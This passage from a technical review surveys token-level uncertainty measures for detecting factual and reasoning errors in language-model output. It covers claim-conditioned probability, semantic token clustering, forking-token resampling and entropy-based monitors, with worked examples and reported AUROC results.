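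Taking the maximum over a phrase avoids the dilution, but taking it over a whole answer brings back the false alarms from free openings. Zhang and colleagues instead add to each keyword's score a share of the scores of earlier keywords, weighted by the model's attention to them. In their results, this step comes between the filter and the entity types. The Caquatto biography falsely says twice that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The model gave "2012" a much higher probability the second time, because it could copy the first mention. The added penalty raises the score of the repeated claim to reflect the doubt about the original. A true statement that refers back to a doubtful one would presumably be penalized too.

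### Commands with fixed syntax

In structured output, such as commands for a machine, a grammar can determine the role of each word in advance. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, trained an 8B Llama model to turn plain English requests into commands for a network switch. A request for a new operator account might become "set system login user netops1 class operator". Here "netops1" is a parameter, a value the user has to supply, while words such as "set" and "login" are keywords from the switch's fixed vocabulary.

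Alsamarneh and Alhussein calculate entropy separately for keywords and parameters. A word's entropy is the maximum over its tokens, so the predictable end of an interface name like "ge-0/0/10" can't lower the word's entropy when the model is uncertain about the beginning. They then average across the words of each type and across several sampled commands.

Their 198 test requests were unclear to varying degrees, either because values were missing or because the task description was vague. Parameter entropy rose with the number of missing values, with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.54 in most settings. The correlation reached 0.85 when the model also received a template of the command. Keyword entropy rose with the vagueness of the description, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.54. The two measures could help an operator decide whether to supply a value, if the parameters are uncertain, or rephrase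 the request, if the keywords are.

It is less clear how well the two scores distinguish the two problems. Each correlation compares one type of entropy with its matching problem, using only requests without the other problem. A vague description might also raise parameter entropy. The correlations also concern how clear the request was, not whether the command was correct. To rank commands by risk, Alsamarneh and Alhussein instead used disagreement between samples, and counted two commands as the same only if they matched exactly. That is stricter than grouping by meaning, but small differences matter here. For example, "mac-limit 10" lets ten devices use a port, while "mac-limit 1" lets only one.

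### Equal weights for unequal alternatives

Suppose two models answer "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon. At the first token, one model splits its probability evenly between "Neil" and "Armstrong", and the other between "Neil" and "Buzz". The first split is between a full name and a surname for the same man, while the second is between two different men. The entropy of the first token is 1 bit in both cases, and every later token has zero entropy.

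Weights based on deletion, word type or the encoder's norms depend only on the question and the written answer. These are the same for both models, so the weights and scores are too. First-token confidence can't separate the models either. Attention could differ between them, but it measures how much "Neil" influences later tokens, not what the model might have written instead.

In terms of the split that Xiao and Wang proposed, token entropy has one part from suitable tokens, $H_t^S$, and another from unsuitable ones, $H_t^U$. A weight multiplies both:

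$$w_t H_t = w_t H_t^S + w_t H_t^U$$

Weighting a token changes how much its whole position counts, but not the proportion of entropy there that is harmless. To change that proportion, a monitor must examine the alternative tokens and determine, for example, that "Armstrong" would have led to the same answer as "Neil" and "Buzz" to a different one.

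## Can alternative next tokens be merged by meaning?

A monitor can substitute each alternative token for the word the model wrote and check whether the claim changes. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score called claim-conditioned probability.

### Claim-conditioned probability

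Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a next-word distribution. When a model writes a biography, the likely next words may begin different claims, such as the year a person graduated or their field of study. They may be different wordings of the same claim, such as "art" or "painting". Or they may change the content of the claim, such as "painting" or "acting" as the field of study. Only this last kind suggests a factual error, so the score should exclude the other two.

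The monitor takes the ten most likely words at a position. (A word can span several tokens, so the model first has to complete the candidates.) An NLI model then compares the claim up to each alternative word with the claim up to the word the model wrote. An alternative that entails the written version counts as the same meaning, and one that contradicts it counts as a rival. A neutral alternative would have started a different claim, so the monitor drops it. For the written word $x_j$, the score is

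$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{\text{entail}} P(x)}{\sum_{\text{entail or contradict}} P(x)}$$

Both sums include the written word itself. Suppose two models correctly write "Marie Curie was born in 1867", with these probabilities for the last word:

| Candidate | Relation to "1867" | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1867 | same | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1868 | contradicts | 0.05 | 0.35 |
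| 1866 | contradicts | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Warsaw | neutral | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Poland | neutral | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Token entropy is 1.81 bits in both models. The first model's probability was split mainly between a date and a place, so its claim-conditioned probability is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The second model's probability was split mainly between different years, so its claim-conditioned probability is 0.45/0.90, or 0.50. Zhang and colleagues inserted type labels before names and dates, which has a similar effect, but an NLI model can also recognise synonyms.

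The test only checks whether the alternative entails what the model wrote. If the model wrote "art", the alternative "painting" entails it and counts toward the top sum. If the model wrote "painting", the alternative "art" doesn't entail it, and a strict NLI model would label the pair neutral. This suits an error monitor, because anyone who studied painting studied art, but not everyone who studied art studied painting.

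To score a whole claim, the monitor multiplies the values of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words always count as 1. If every word except the year is certain, the risk score for the claim about Curie's birth year is 0.18 in the first model and 0.50 in the second.

The NLI model needs some context, but not much. Fadeeva and colleagues gave it only the earlier words of the same claim. Giving it the whole sentence so far lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59, because the shared text made it label nearly every pair as entailment. Giving it the words without context lowered AUROC to 0.64.

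### Tests on biographies and short answers

In the main English test, four models wrote biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the texts into claims, and FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, labelled each claim using Wikipedia. Claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.71, 0.05 to 0.08 higher than that of the highest token entropy in the claim.

People also labelled 100 claims by one of the models, Vicuna 13b. Against these labels, claim-conditioned probability scored 0.78, token entropy 0.69 and FactScore 0.72. The lead over FactScore may be chance, because only about 30 of the claims were false, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly 0.05. If real, it would be remarkable, since FactScore checks claims against Wikipedia and claim-conditioned probability uses no outside information.

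Later tests confirm the advantage over token entropy, though it is often smaller. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, 2024) repeated the biography test with GPT-4 as the judge. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (*MUCH*, 2025) used factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. *Kernel Token Contradiction*, from the same group as *MUCH*, covers 16 models, and its main test uses only human-labelled answers.

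| Test | Claim-conditioned probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fadeeva and colleagues, human labels | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Vashurin and colleagues, English, Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Dentan and colleagues | 0.772 | 0.737 |
| *Kernel Token Contradiction*, human labels | 0.691 | 0.673 |

The first two tests share some authors and use biographies, where a model is free to choose which fact comes next. The answers in *MUCH* averaged 24.5 tokens and responded to a specific question, so the models probably had less of this freedom. Dentan and colleagues also left function words out of every score, including token entropy. That may have narrowed the gap too, although skipping function words did not improve plain probability in Fadeeva and colleagues' test.

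Estimates of how much time the score adds vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues report that it added 3% to 8% to the time needed to generate the biographies, not counting the time to split them into claims. Dentan and colleagues measured 124%. Their splitting method, a set of rules that starts a new claim at function words and punctuation, takes only 0.2% of generation time.

### Grouping the vocabulary in advance

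In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) group tokens with similar meanings once, before the language model answers anything, instead of using the NLI model.

A language model stores two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for predicting it. Cao and colleagues join each token's two vectors and sort the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar vectors. In Llama-3-8B, one cluster contains "TV", "tv", "television" and the fragment "televis". They leave out numerals, since two numerals with similar vectors can have different values. The sorting takes between 48 seconds and 34 minutes, depending on the model.

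While the model writes, the monitor adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster as the written one. It also includes any token that is a prefix of the text that follows, ignoring capitals and spaces. If the model wrote "television" as a single token, "tele" counts too, because it could have been the start of the same word. If $T_i$ is the combined set at position $i$, the score for the answer is

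$$1 - \prod_i \sum_{t \in T_i} p_i(t)$$

Suppose a model writes "Most people followed the Moon landing on TV", and for the last word it gave "TV" a probability of 0.45, "television" 0.40 and "radio" 0.15. Merging "TV" and "television" raises the probability of the chosen meaning from 0.45 to 0.85. The entropy at this position falls from 1.46 to 0.61 bits, and the difference of 0.85 bits is the entropy of wording. If the only other uncertain position has a merged probability of 0.9, the risk score is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.235$, compared with 0.595 if "TV" and "television" are not merged.

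Synonyms can distort a monitor even when they don't affect the model's choice. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from synonyms can't change which option wins a multiple-choice question if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "TV" has probability 0.6, "radio" has 0.2, and "television", which isn't one of the options, has 0.2, synonyms can't change the choice of "TV". But a monitor that uses 0.6 instead of 0.8, the combined probability of "TV" and "television", still overstates the risk of error.

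### What wording costs a short answer

Cao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, using GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. They also removed each part of the method in turn. With both removed, the score is one minus the probability of the answer, so the full method's gain over this baseline roughly measures how much competition between wordings worsens error detection. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models, and the last column gives the range of gains for individual models.

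| Dataset | Plain probability | Prefixes only | Clusters only | Both | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.753 | 0.760 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.032–0.057 |
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.011–0.022 |
| WebQuestions | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.019–0.033 |

The gains are consistent but modest. On TriviaQA, prefixes alone account for about two thirds of the gain, so much of the problem there seems to be capitalization and word splitting rather than true synonyms. On Natural Questions, nearly all of the gain comes from the clusters.

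These figures apply to answers of a few words, because the prompts contained short example answers such as "Lorne Balfe" and "bed". Such answers leave little room to vary the opening or the order of facts. Differences in wording could hurt the monitor much more in a paragraph, but merging neighbouring tokens would undo only part of that harm.

Semantic Token Clustering had a higher AUROC than claim-conditioned probability in 16 of 18 pairings of model and dataset, by 0.007 on average over all 18. Its larger advantage was speed, as it added 0.5% to 7% to generation time while claim-conditioned probability added 62% to 221%, an average reduction in overhead of 98%. Clustering also did better than semantic entropy, which used five extra sampled answers and averaged 0.774, 0.833 and 0.714 on the three datasets. Plain probability also beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

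Halving the number of clusters to 8,000 changed AUROC by at most 0.001, but the choice of clustering rule can matter much more. One rule joins two clusters whenever their closest members are similar, so a chain of near neighbours can put unrelated words in the same cluster. This rule lowered AUROC for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions from 0.777 to 0.652, well below the AUROC of plain probability.

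### Contradictions from word counts

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (August 2026) uses word counts from Wikipedia to estimate which candidate tokens contradict each other. If a model splits its probability between "699" and "499" after "$1,", the price is uncertain, whereas a split between "an" and "the" after "$1,699 with" affects only the phrasing. For every token, the method lists the three to five tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. Two tokens with the same neighbours can replace each other in a sentence, which the method uses as evidence that they contradict each other. If one token is a prefix of the other, the method treats them as compatible.

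This is nearly the reverse of clustering. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, which Semantic Token Clustering takes as a sign of the same meaning. Neither inference is reliable, because synonyms and rival answers both fit the same gap in a sentence. In a check on 300 word pairs, synonyms had an average compatibility of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and related words with different meanings averaged 0.57. Pairs of months scored an appropriately low 0.24. But pairs of animals scored 0.83, almost as high as synonyms, so a monitor might mistake doubt about which animal a story mentions for a choice of wording.

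The method combines these scores with the probabilities of the 24 most likely tokens and computes an entropy in the same way as kernel language entropy. Its heat kernel also counts indirect links, which can make the entropy too low here. Suppose "699" and "499" each have a probability of 0.5 and the other 22 candidates have practically none. With one of the recommended settings ($\tau = 0.3$), the formula gives 0.99 bits if every pair of candidates has a compatibility of 0.2, and 0.13 bits if every pair has 0.9. But if only the two prices have a compatibility of 0.2 and all other pairs have 0.9, it gives 0.18 bits. The improbable candidates link the two prices, so the entropy misses almost all of the doubt about the price. This matters less after "$1,", where most candidates will be numbers, than at a position where the candidates are mixed.

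On the 698 human-labelled answers, the method's best AUROC was 0.680, between 0.673 for token entropy and 0.691 for claim-conditioned probability. It did better among the claims it ranked as riskiest. Up to the point where 20% of the errors were caught, its average precision was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for token entropy and 0.69 for claim-conditioned probability. It took under 6% of generation time without a graphics processor. However, the researchers chose its settings on the same 698 answers, and on 4,673 automatically labelled ones its precision only matched claim-conditioned probability's, at 0.94.

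### Where the immediate alternatives mislead

In both claim-conditioned probability and Semantic Token Clustering, merging raises the probability of what the model wrote or leaves it unchanged, so every risk score falls or stays the same. Merging helps by lowering the scores of correct answers more than those of errors. Confident errors already have scores near zero, and merging cannot raise them.

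All of these methods need the model's probabilities, and clustering also needs its embeddings, which companies seldom release for closed models. Partial access weakens the scores. Fadeeva and colleagues could get only five alternatives per position from GPT-3.5-turbo, where their method had its lowest English AUROC, 0.58. Cutting the alternatives from ten to five for an open model lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

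Clusters made in advance can merge words that share only one of their senses. In Llama-3-8B, "plane" and "aircraft" are in the same cluster, although a plane can also be a flat surface. Cao and colleagues point out that a model rarely gives much probability to a word that doesn't fit the context, so "aircraft" would get almost none in a geometry problem. Merging related words that both fit the context is a bigger problem. The same cluster contains "planes", so the model would appear confident even if it were uncertain whether an attack destroyed one plane or several.

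"The" and "In" can begin sentences that make the same claim, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "In Australia, the capital is Canberra", but clustering by meaning would not group them because they aren't synonyms. Skipping function words avoids a false alarm here only by ignoring the position, and it doesn't help when the answer starts with a content word. Suppose a model answers "Canberra", having given that word a probability of 0.30, "The" 0.65 and "Sydney" 0.05. Clustering leaves "Canberra" at 0.30, so the model looks unsure of the answer when it may only be choosing how to start the sentence. An NLI model would probably label "The" neutral, so claim-conditioned probability would leave it out and come to 0.30/0.35, or 0.86.

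That figure seems better, but computing it means dropping 65% of the model's probability without knowing which answers would have followed. If answers that start with "The" name Canberra 40% of the time and Sydney 60%, the model's total probability for Canberra is $0.30 + 0.65 \times 0.40 = 0.56$. A neutral alternative may be harmless, or it may lead to a different answer after more tokens.

Lists can cause false alarms in the opposite way. If a model names the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and every order is equally likely, clustering multiplies 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The product is 1/120, so a perfect answer gets a risk score above 0.99. Claim-conditioned probability gives the same result if the NLI model labels "France" as contradicting "China", and a score of zero if it labels them neutral. Fadeeva and colleagues meant to exclude uncertainty about the order of claims,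 but whether the score does so depends on an NLI model that is given only the beginning of the list.

Sometimes alternative tokens differ in meaning only through the word that follows. Suppose a model is evenly split between "The largest land animal is an elephant" and "The largest land animal is a giraffe". All of the entropy falls on the choice between "an" and "a", after which the animal's name is certain. A monitor that skips function words therefore gives both answers a risk of zero.

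In longer texts, the difference between two tokens may not appear for many sentences. "First" and "Let" don't contradict each other as the start of a solution, but Kim and No found with one base model that the choice of opener can affect how many problems the model solves, which can't be seen from the words alone. To learn whether two openings lead to the same answer, a monitor has to let the model continue from each of them to the end. Claim-conditioned probability also works less well on long outputs. Vashurin and colleagues measured how much answer quality improves when a system rejects the most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 equals random rejection and 1 is ideal. The method scored about 0.6 on outputs of up to 24 characters and 0.36 on those over 210. On the longer outputs, the best method based on sampled answers scored 0.64. The long outputs came from different tasks, so length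 may not be the only reason for the drop.

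## Which branching points change the outcome of a chain of reasoning?

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a choice near the start can affect the answer hundreds of words later. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls the high-entropy tokens in these chains forking tokens, because the reasoning may continue in different ways from there. Some of these forks affect the final answer, while others affect only the wording of the argument.

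### Are high-entropy tokens decision points?

The name comes from an analysis of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "unless", "since", "thus" and "suppose", which can introduce a new step or a change of direction.

The researchers then varied the sampling temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens than at the others. Raising it did far less harm at the high-entropy tokens than at the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

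The second result would probably occur even if every high-entropy token were just a choice of wording. Where one token is nearly certain, most of the alternatives are mistakes, so a higher temperature is bound to produce more of them. The first result is harder to explain by wording alone, which suggests that at least some of these choices affect the answer. But the experiment changed the temperature at all high-entropy tokens together, so it can't show which ones affect the answer.

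A training experiment has the same limit. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as with updates on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B did better, by 11 percentage points on AIME 2025. Updating only on the other 80% gave much worse results. This is partly expected, because training can change little where the model is already nearly certain of the next token.

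### Planning tokens and phrasing

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified tokens by function instead of entropy. They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups contain phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that", which recur across many problems because they guide the argument. Every token in these phrases counts as a planning token, and all others count as execution tokens.

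More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that group. Wang and colleagues conclude that most high-entropy tokens reflect variation in phrasing rather than a choice of strategy.

This asymmetry arises largely because planning tokens are rare. The two figures imply that they made up less than 6% of all tokens, so they could have filled at most a fifth of the top 30% by entropy, even if every one of them had ranked there. They were at least 1.7 times as common in the top 30% as they would be by chance.

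A token's function doesn't determine whether its entropy is harmless. Execution tokens include the numbers in a calculation, and writing 21 instead of 12 can change the answer without changing the plan. Conversely, "let's try" and "we could try" may introduce the same plan. Wang and colleagues did not check whether different tokens at the same position led to different answers.

### Continuing from each alternative

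That check is simple in principle: replace the token, let the model finish many times and compare the final answers. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, call their version rollout-based forking token detection, where a rollout is a continuation to the end. They applied it to models that decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. The procedure has four steps:

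1. The model writes a response with greedy decoding, and the procedure picks the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, it takes the three most likely alternatives to the token that the model wrote.
3. The model writes ten continuations from each alternative, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. The procedure computes the share of continuations whose final answer differs from the original one. If this share exceeds one half for any of the three alternatives, the position counts as a fork.

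Pang and colleagues describe a high-entropy position where the main candidates were "company" and "company's". The two mean nearly the same, so the choice between them was not a real decision. In another response, they identify two real forks. The choice between "2024" and "2023" determined which year the model assigned to a number, and the choice between "different" and "consistent" determined its verdict.

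Where the forks occurred also depended on how the model was trained. In a model trained on human-written explanations before reinforcement learning, they were often at words specific to the task, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". In a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, they were more often at "but", "if" and "because". A monitor therefore can't safely treat connectives as harmless, and a list of suspicious words compiled for one model may not work for another.

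The procedure never continues from the original token, so it can report a fork where the choice of token has no effect. Suppose that from some position the model will answer "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time, whatever the next token is. If the original response ended in "yes", about 60% of the continuations from each alternative token will end in "no", and the procedure will probably report a fork. Continuing from the original token as well would reveal the error, since about 60% of those continuations would also end in "no".

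Ten continuations also give a noisy estimate. If the true share of different answers is 40% for each of the three alternatives, there is a 42% chance that at least one estimated share will exceed one half.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) start from a single response, usually a greedy one, and resample from the alternatives at every token instead of using entropy to choose positions. This gives an outcome distribution for each position, which is the share of continuations that end in each answer. A fork is a position where these shares change abruptly. The forks they found included punctuation marks, so a monitor that skips punctuation can miss a choice that changes the answer.

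*Forking Fast* (2026) addresses how to tell such changes from sampling noise. Estimated from many samples, the outcome distribution is smooth at almost every position and jumps at only a few, but an estimate from few samples fluctuates everywhere. If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the difference between the estimates at two neighbouring positions has a standard error of 22 points. A hundred continuations reduce these errors to 5 and 7 points. *Forking Fast* tries to reduce the number of samples needed by using a statistical model. This is plausible because the true shares stay flat or drift slowly over long stretches, so samples at one position also help estimate the shares at neighbouring positions.

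This test takes far more computation than sampling a few complete answers. Pang and colleagues' settings require $5 \times 3 \times 10 = 150$ continuations per response. If the five positions are spread evenly through the text, the average continuation is about half as long as the response, so the test generates about 75 times as many tokens as the response contains. Testing every position of a 500-token response in the same way would take 15,000 continuations.

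### Forks in the method, forks in the answer and errors

A small example shows what the test can reveal. A shirt costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. The correct answer is £100, because £80 is 80% of the original price. A common mistake is to add 20% to £80, which gives £96. Suppose a model can begin its solution in three ways, and that many continuations from each give these shares:

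| First token | Probability | Continuations ending in £100 | Continuations ending in £96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" (the original price be $x$) | 0.45 | 90% | 10% |
| "Since" (£80 is 80% of the price) | 0.35 | 90% | 10% |
| "Adding" (20% to £80) | 0.20 | 20% | 80% |

Choosing between "Let" and "Since" changes the method, because "Let" leads to an equation and "Since" to a direct calculation, but each final answer is as common after one as after the other. Choosing "Adding" instead changes how common each answer is.

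The shares also make it possible to calculate how much of the token's entropy concerns the answer. Let $T$ be the first token and $A$ the final answer. The mutual information of the two is the amount by which knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average:

$$I(T;A) = H(A) - \sum_v p(v)\,H(A \mid T = v)$$

Before the first token, the chance of £100 is $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, so the answer has 0.80 bits of entropy. Once the first token is known, the answer's entropy falls to 0.52 bits on average, so the mutual information between the token and the answer is 0.28 bits. The token's own entropy is 1.51 bits, so more than four fifths of it has no bearing on the answer. If "Let" and "Since" were the only options, the mutual information would be zero and all of the token's entropy would be harmless.

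Neither kind of fork is itself an error. If the model writes "Let" and then correctly answers £100, the position is still a fork in the answer, because "Adding" would probably have led to £96. A monitor that flags every such fork raises a false alarm here. A fork can also lie between two wrong answers. And if every beginning leads to £96, the answer has no fork, although the model is certain to be wrong. Resampling can locate where the model settles on an answer, but it can't determine whether that answer is correct.

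### Near-synonyms can lead to different answers

Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, looked for forks by type of word in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, by counting how often tokens of each type had an entropy above 1.0.

| Type of word | Gemma-3-4b-it | Phi-4-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectives | 40.9% | 56.8% |
| Negations | 12.3% | 34.5% |
| Quantifiers | 6.9% | 42.8% |
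| Punctuation | 3.7% | 25.3% |
| Numbers | 1.0% | 20.6% |

Connectives had the highest rate in both models, but they made up only about 18% of the tokens in the top tenth by entropy. A monitor that checked only connectives would therefore miss most of these high-entropy tokens.

When a connective had high entropy, the model's five most likely candidates usually included another connective. Park and Lei interpret this as real doubt about the direction of the argument, but it would also happen if the model were choosing between "but" and "however".

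One experiment replaced single tokens in solutions to deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing a connective with a random one made 22.8% of correct solutions wrong, while replacing some other high-entropy token with a random token made 13.0% wrong. This supports the idea that connectives matter more than other uncertain tokens.

The most informative replacement for an error monitor is the third kind, which swapped a connective for another of the same logical class, such as "however" for "but", and still turned 21.7% of correct solutions wrong. This was almost as harmful as using a random connective. The classes are broad (the one for contrast also includes "unlike" and "rather than"), so not all of these pairs were synonyms. Even so, an equivalence test that merges "but" with "however" may be wrong to treat the choice between them as harmless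 in a long argument.

Chance could also explain the result. Any change to the text can send the model down a slightly different path, which may fail if the model solves the problem only some of the time. The ZebraLogic results fit this explanation. Replacing one connective at random turned 41.1% of correct solutions wrong but also turned 16.2% of wrong solutions right. Overall, 26.1% of the puzzles changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but accuracy fell only from 39.7% to 33.2% because these changes partly offset each other. Measuring how much the word itself contributed would require sampling many continuations from both the old and the new connective.

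The logical relation that a connective expresses seems to matter in some cases. With Gemma-3-4b-it, Park and Lei replaced causal connectives such as "therefore" in wrong solutions. Switching to a connective that introduces an example repaired the solution 38.6% of the time, and switching to one that expresses contrast repaired it 26.9% of the time.

### Averages, spikes and variance

Because resampling is so expensive, several systems look for important forks in the entropy values alone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, average the entropy over a window of $w$ consecutive tokens:

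$$\frac{H_t + H_{t+1} + \dots + H_{t+w-1}}{w}$$

One argument for averaging entropy over several tokens is that a choice of wording usually affects one token, whereas doubt about the next step lasts for several. Suppose the first token of a passage is a free choice of wording with 2.8 bits of entropy, and the next three tokens have 0.1 bits each. The average over the four tokens is 0.78 bits. A second passage with 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 bits has a lower peak but a higher average, 1.15 bits. A threshold of 1 bit on the average flags only the second passage, while a threshold of 2 bits on single tokens flags only the first.

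Windows of four to eight tokens worked best in Chen and colleagues' test. Single tokens gave too many false alarms from punctuation and function words, and windows of 16 to 32 tokens included too many predictable tokens. However, the test measured how well each window found "reasoning-critical" tokens, not whether those tokens changed the answer. The "reasoning-critical" tokens seem to come from a list of words, such as "but" and "therefore", that a GPT model had classed as relevant to reasoning.

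Averaging can also hide a factual error. In the earlier example of the wrong answer "Almaty", a four-token average starting at the city's name would be only 0.45 bits. A live monitor would also have to wait for the rest of the window before scoring a token.

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, look for isolated spikes in entropy instead. They flag a token if its entropy is more than four standard deviations above the mean of the previous 25 tokens. The threshold adapts to different models and passages, but it doesn't distinguish a choice of wording from genuine uncertainty. If the recent tokens have a mean of 0.2 bits and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.4 bits, so a harmless opening word with 2.8 bits will be flagged.

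When the system flags a token, it adjusts the model's hidden state to make the next choice more certain. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 49.3% to 61.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 51.0% to 51.2% on problems from AMC, another mathematics competition. The gains suggest that intervening at flagged tokens can help. They don't show at how many of those tokens a different choice would have changed the answer, since an adjustment at a harmless token may have had no effect.

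Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, combine the average with the variance. They note that neither is enough alone, because a high average can come from harmless alternatives and a high variance from an ordinary transition between steps. They computed both over the last 15 tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B and counted a value as high if it was in the top quarter. A language model located the errors and traced which ones had led to others. Root errors are those that didn't follow from an earlier error.

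| Entropy over the last 15 tokens | Rate of root errors in the first solution |
|---|---|
| Low average, low variance | 1.4% |
| High average only | 6.3% |
| High variance only | 5.2% |
| Both high | 18.7% |

The rates are too high to be shares of individual tokens, so they are useful mainly for comparison. On four other problem sets, the same model made between one and seven root errors per first solution, whereas 1.4% of several thousand tokens would be dozens of errors.

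For predicting a root error, the average alone had an AUROC of 0.642 and the variance alone 0.615. Using both gave 0.724, and adding their product raised it to 0.816. The product helps because it is large only when both values are high. This is a big improvement for a signal that requires no extra generation, and it concerns actual errors, not just words that look important. The evidence comes from one model's work on mathematics and science problems, however, and a passage that mixes free choices of wording with predictable tokens could also have a high average and a high variance. (Trained detectors can learn such combinations from data.)

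### Entropy where a solution goes wrong

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where a solution first goes wrong. They split a small reasoning model's attempts at AMC and AIME problems into segments at the paragraph breaks. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its judgments. They defined a failure onset as an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one.

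More than 85% of the onsets occurred in the first 30% of the text. After that, the model often continued at length with steps that made sense locally but relied on the mistake. In 43.5% of the failed attempts, only one segment was itself invalid. A score that averages entropy over the whole attempt would dilute the signal from such a segment with everything that follows.

Mean entropy rose sharply in the segment where the failure began, compared with the segments around it. Paragraph breaks alone don't explain the rise, because although entropy is usually high just after a break, every segment starts after one. Invalid segments also had higher entropy than valid ones on average. But the two distributions overlapped, and we can't tell from the difference in averages how many valid segments a monitor would flag by mistake.

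Zhu and colleagues then had the model continue several times from the last valid segment of each failed attempt. In more than 20% of these attempts, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. The model could therefore still have succeeded from that segment, and a later branching point changed the outcome. In the other attempts, the model may have lacked the ability to solve the problem, or the correct path may have been too rare to appear in the sample.

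Their system for correcting failures checks the entropy of the first token after each paragraph break. If the entropy is unusually high for the text so far, the system branches into three short continuations. One continues normally, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:". The system keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy. This takes much less compute than completing the solution many times, but the continuations stop before the final answer, so the system can't check whether they would have reached the same answer. It may also select a confident mistake over a correct step that the model could have worded in several ways.

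## Can a detector be trained to tell wording from doubt?

The methods above apply hand-written rules, such as skipping function words or merging synonyms. A trained detector instead learns from labelled examples. Ideally the labels would mark each high-entropy token as either a free choice of wording or real doubt, but nobody has such labels on a large scale. Researchers use substitutes, such as the confidence of a larger model or the results of a web search. The detector learns to ignore whatever these labels leave out, including things that an error monitor should notice.

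### Labels from larger models

A weak model may spread its probability over several continuations of "Vänern is the largest lake in", but a better model would put most of it on "Sweden". After "Vänern is", even a perfect model would have high entropy, because the sentence could continue in many ways. This suggests comparing models of different sizes, since entropy caused by missing knowledge should disappear as models grow, while entropy inherent in the text should remain.

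Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, applied this idea to seven models from the Pythia family, which share their training data and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model had higher entropy than the largest in about 90% of contexts. For each context $c$, they describe entropy as a curve $e_c(s)$ that falls with the logarithm of model size, $s$, towards a floor $z_c$. The floor stands for the entropy of an imaginary, infinitely large model. The risk score is the part of the largest real model's entropy that lies above the floor:

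$$R_c = e_c(s_{\max}) - z_c$$

In the earlier example, the opening of the correct answer about Canberra had 2.8 bits of entropy, and the city in the wrong answer about Almaty had 1.5. If the floors are 2.6 bits for the opening and 0.1 for the city, subtracting them gives scores of 0.2 and 1.4, and the error now looks riskier than the correct answer's opening.

Running seven models at every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model, the token-level hallucination forecaster, to predict the curve from the preceding text. Its predictions of the largest model's entropy correlated at 0.84 with the real values. But they concede that such a small model can't store, for example, how many screenwriters every film has. It can learn that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name has to follow. It is therefore closer to a learned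 filter for types of position than to a test of a model's knowledge. Because it predicts the large model's entropy from the text alone, a given text gets the same score whichever model wrote it.

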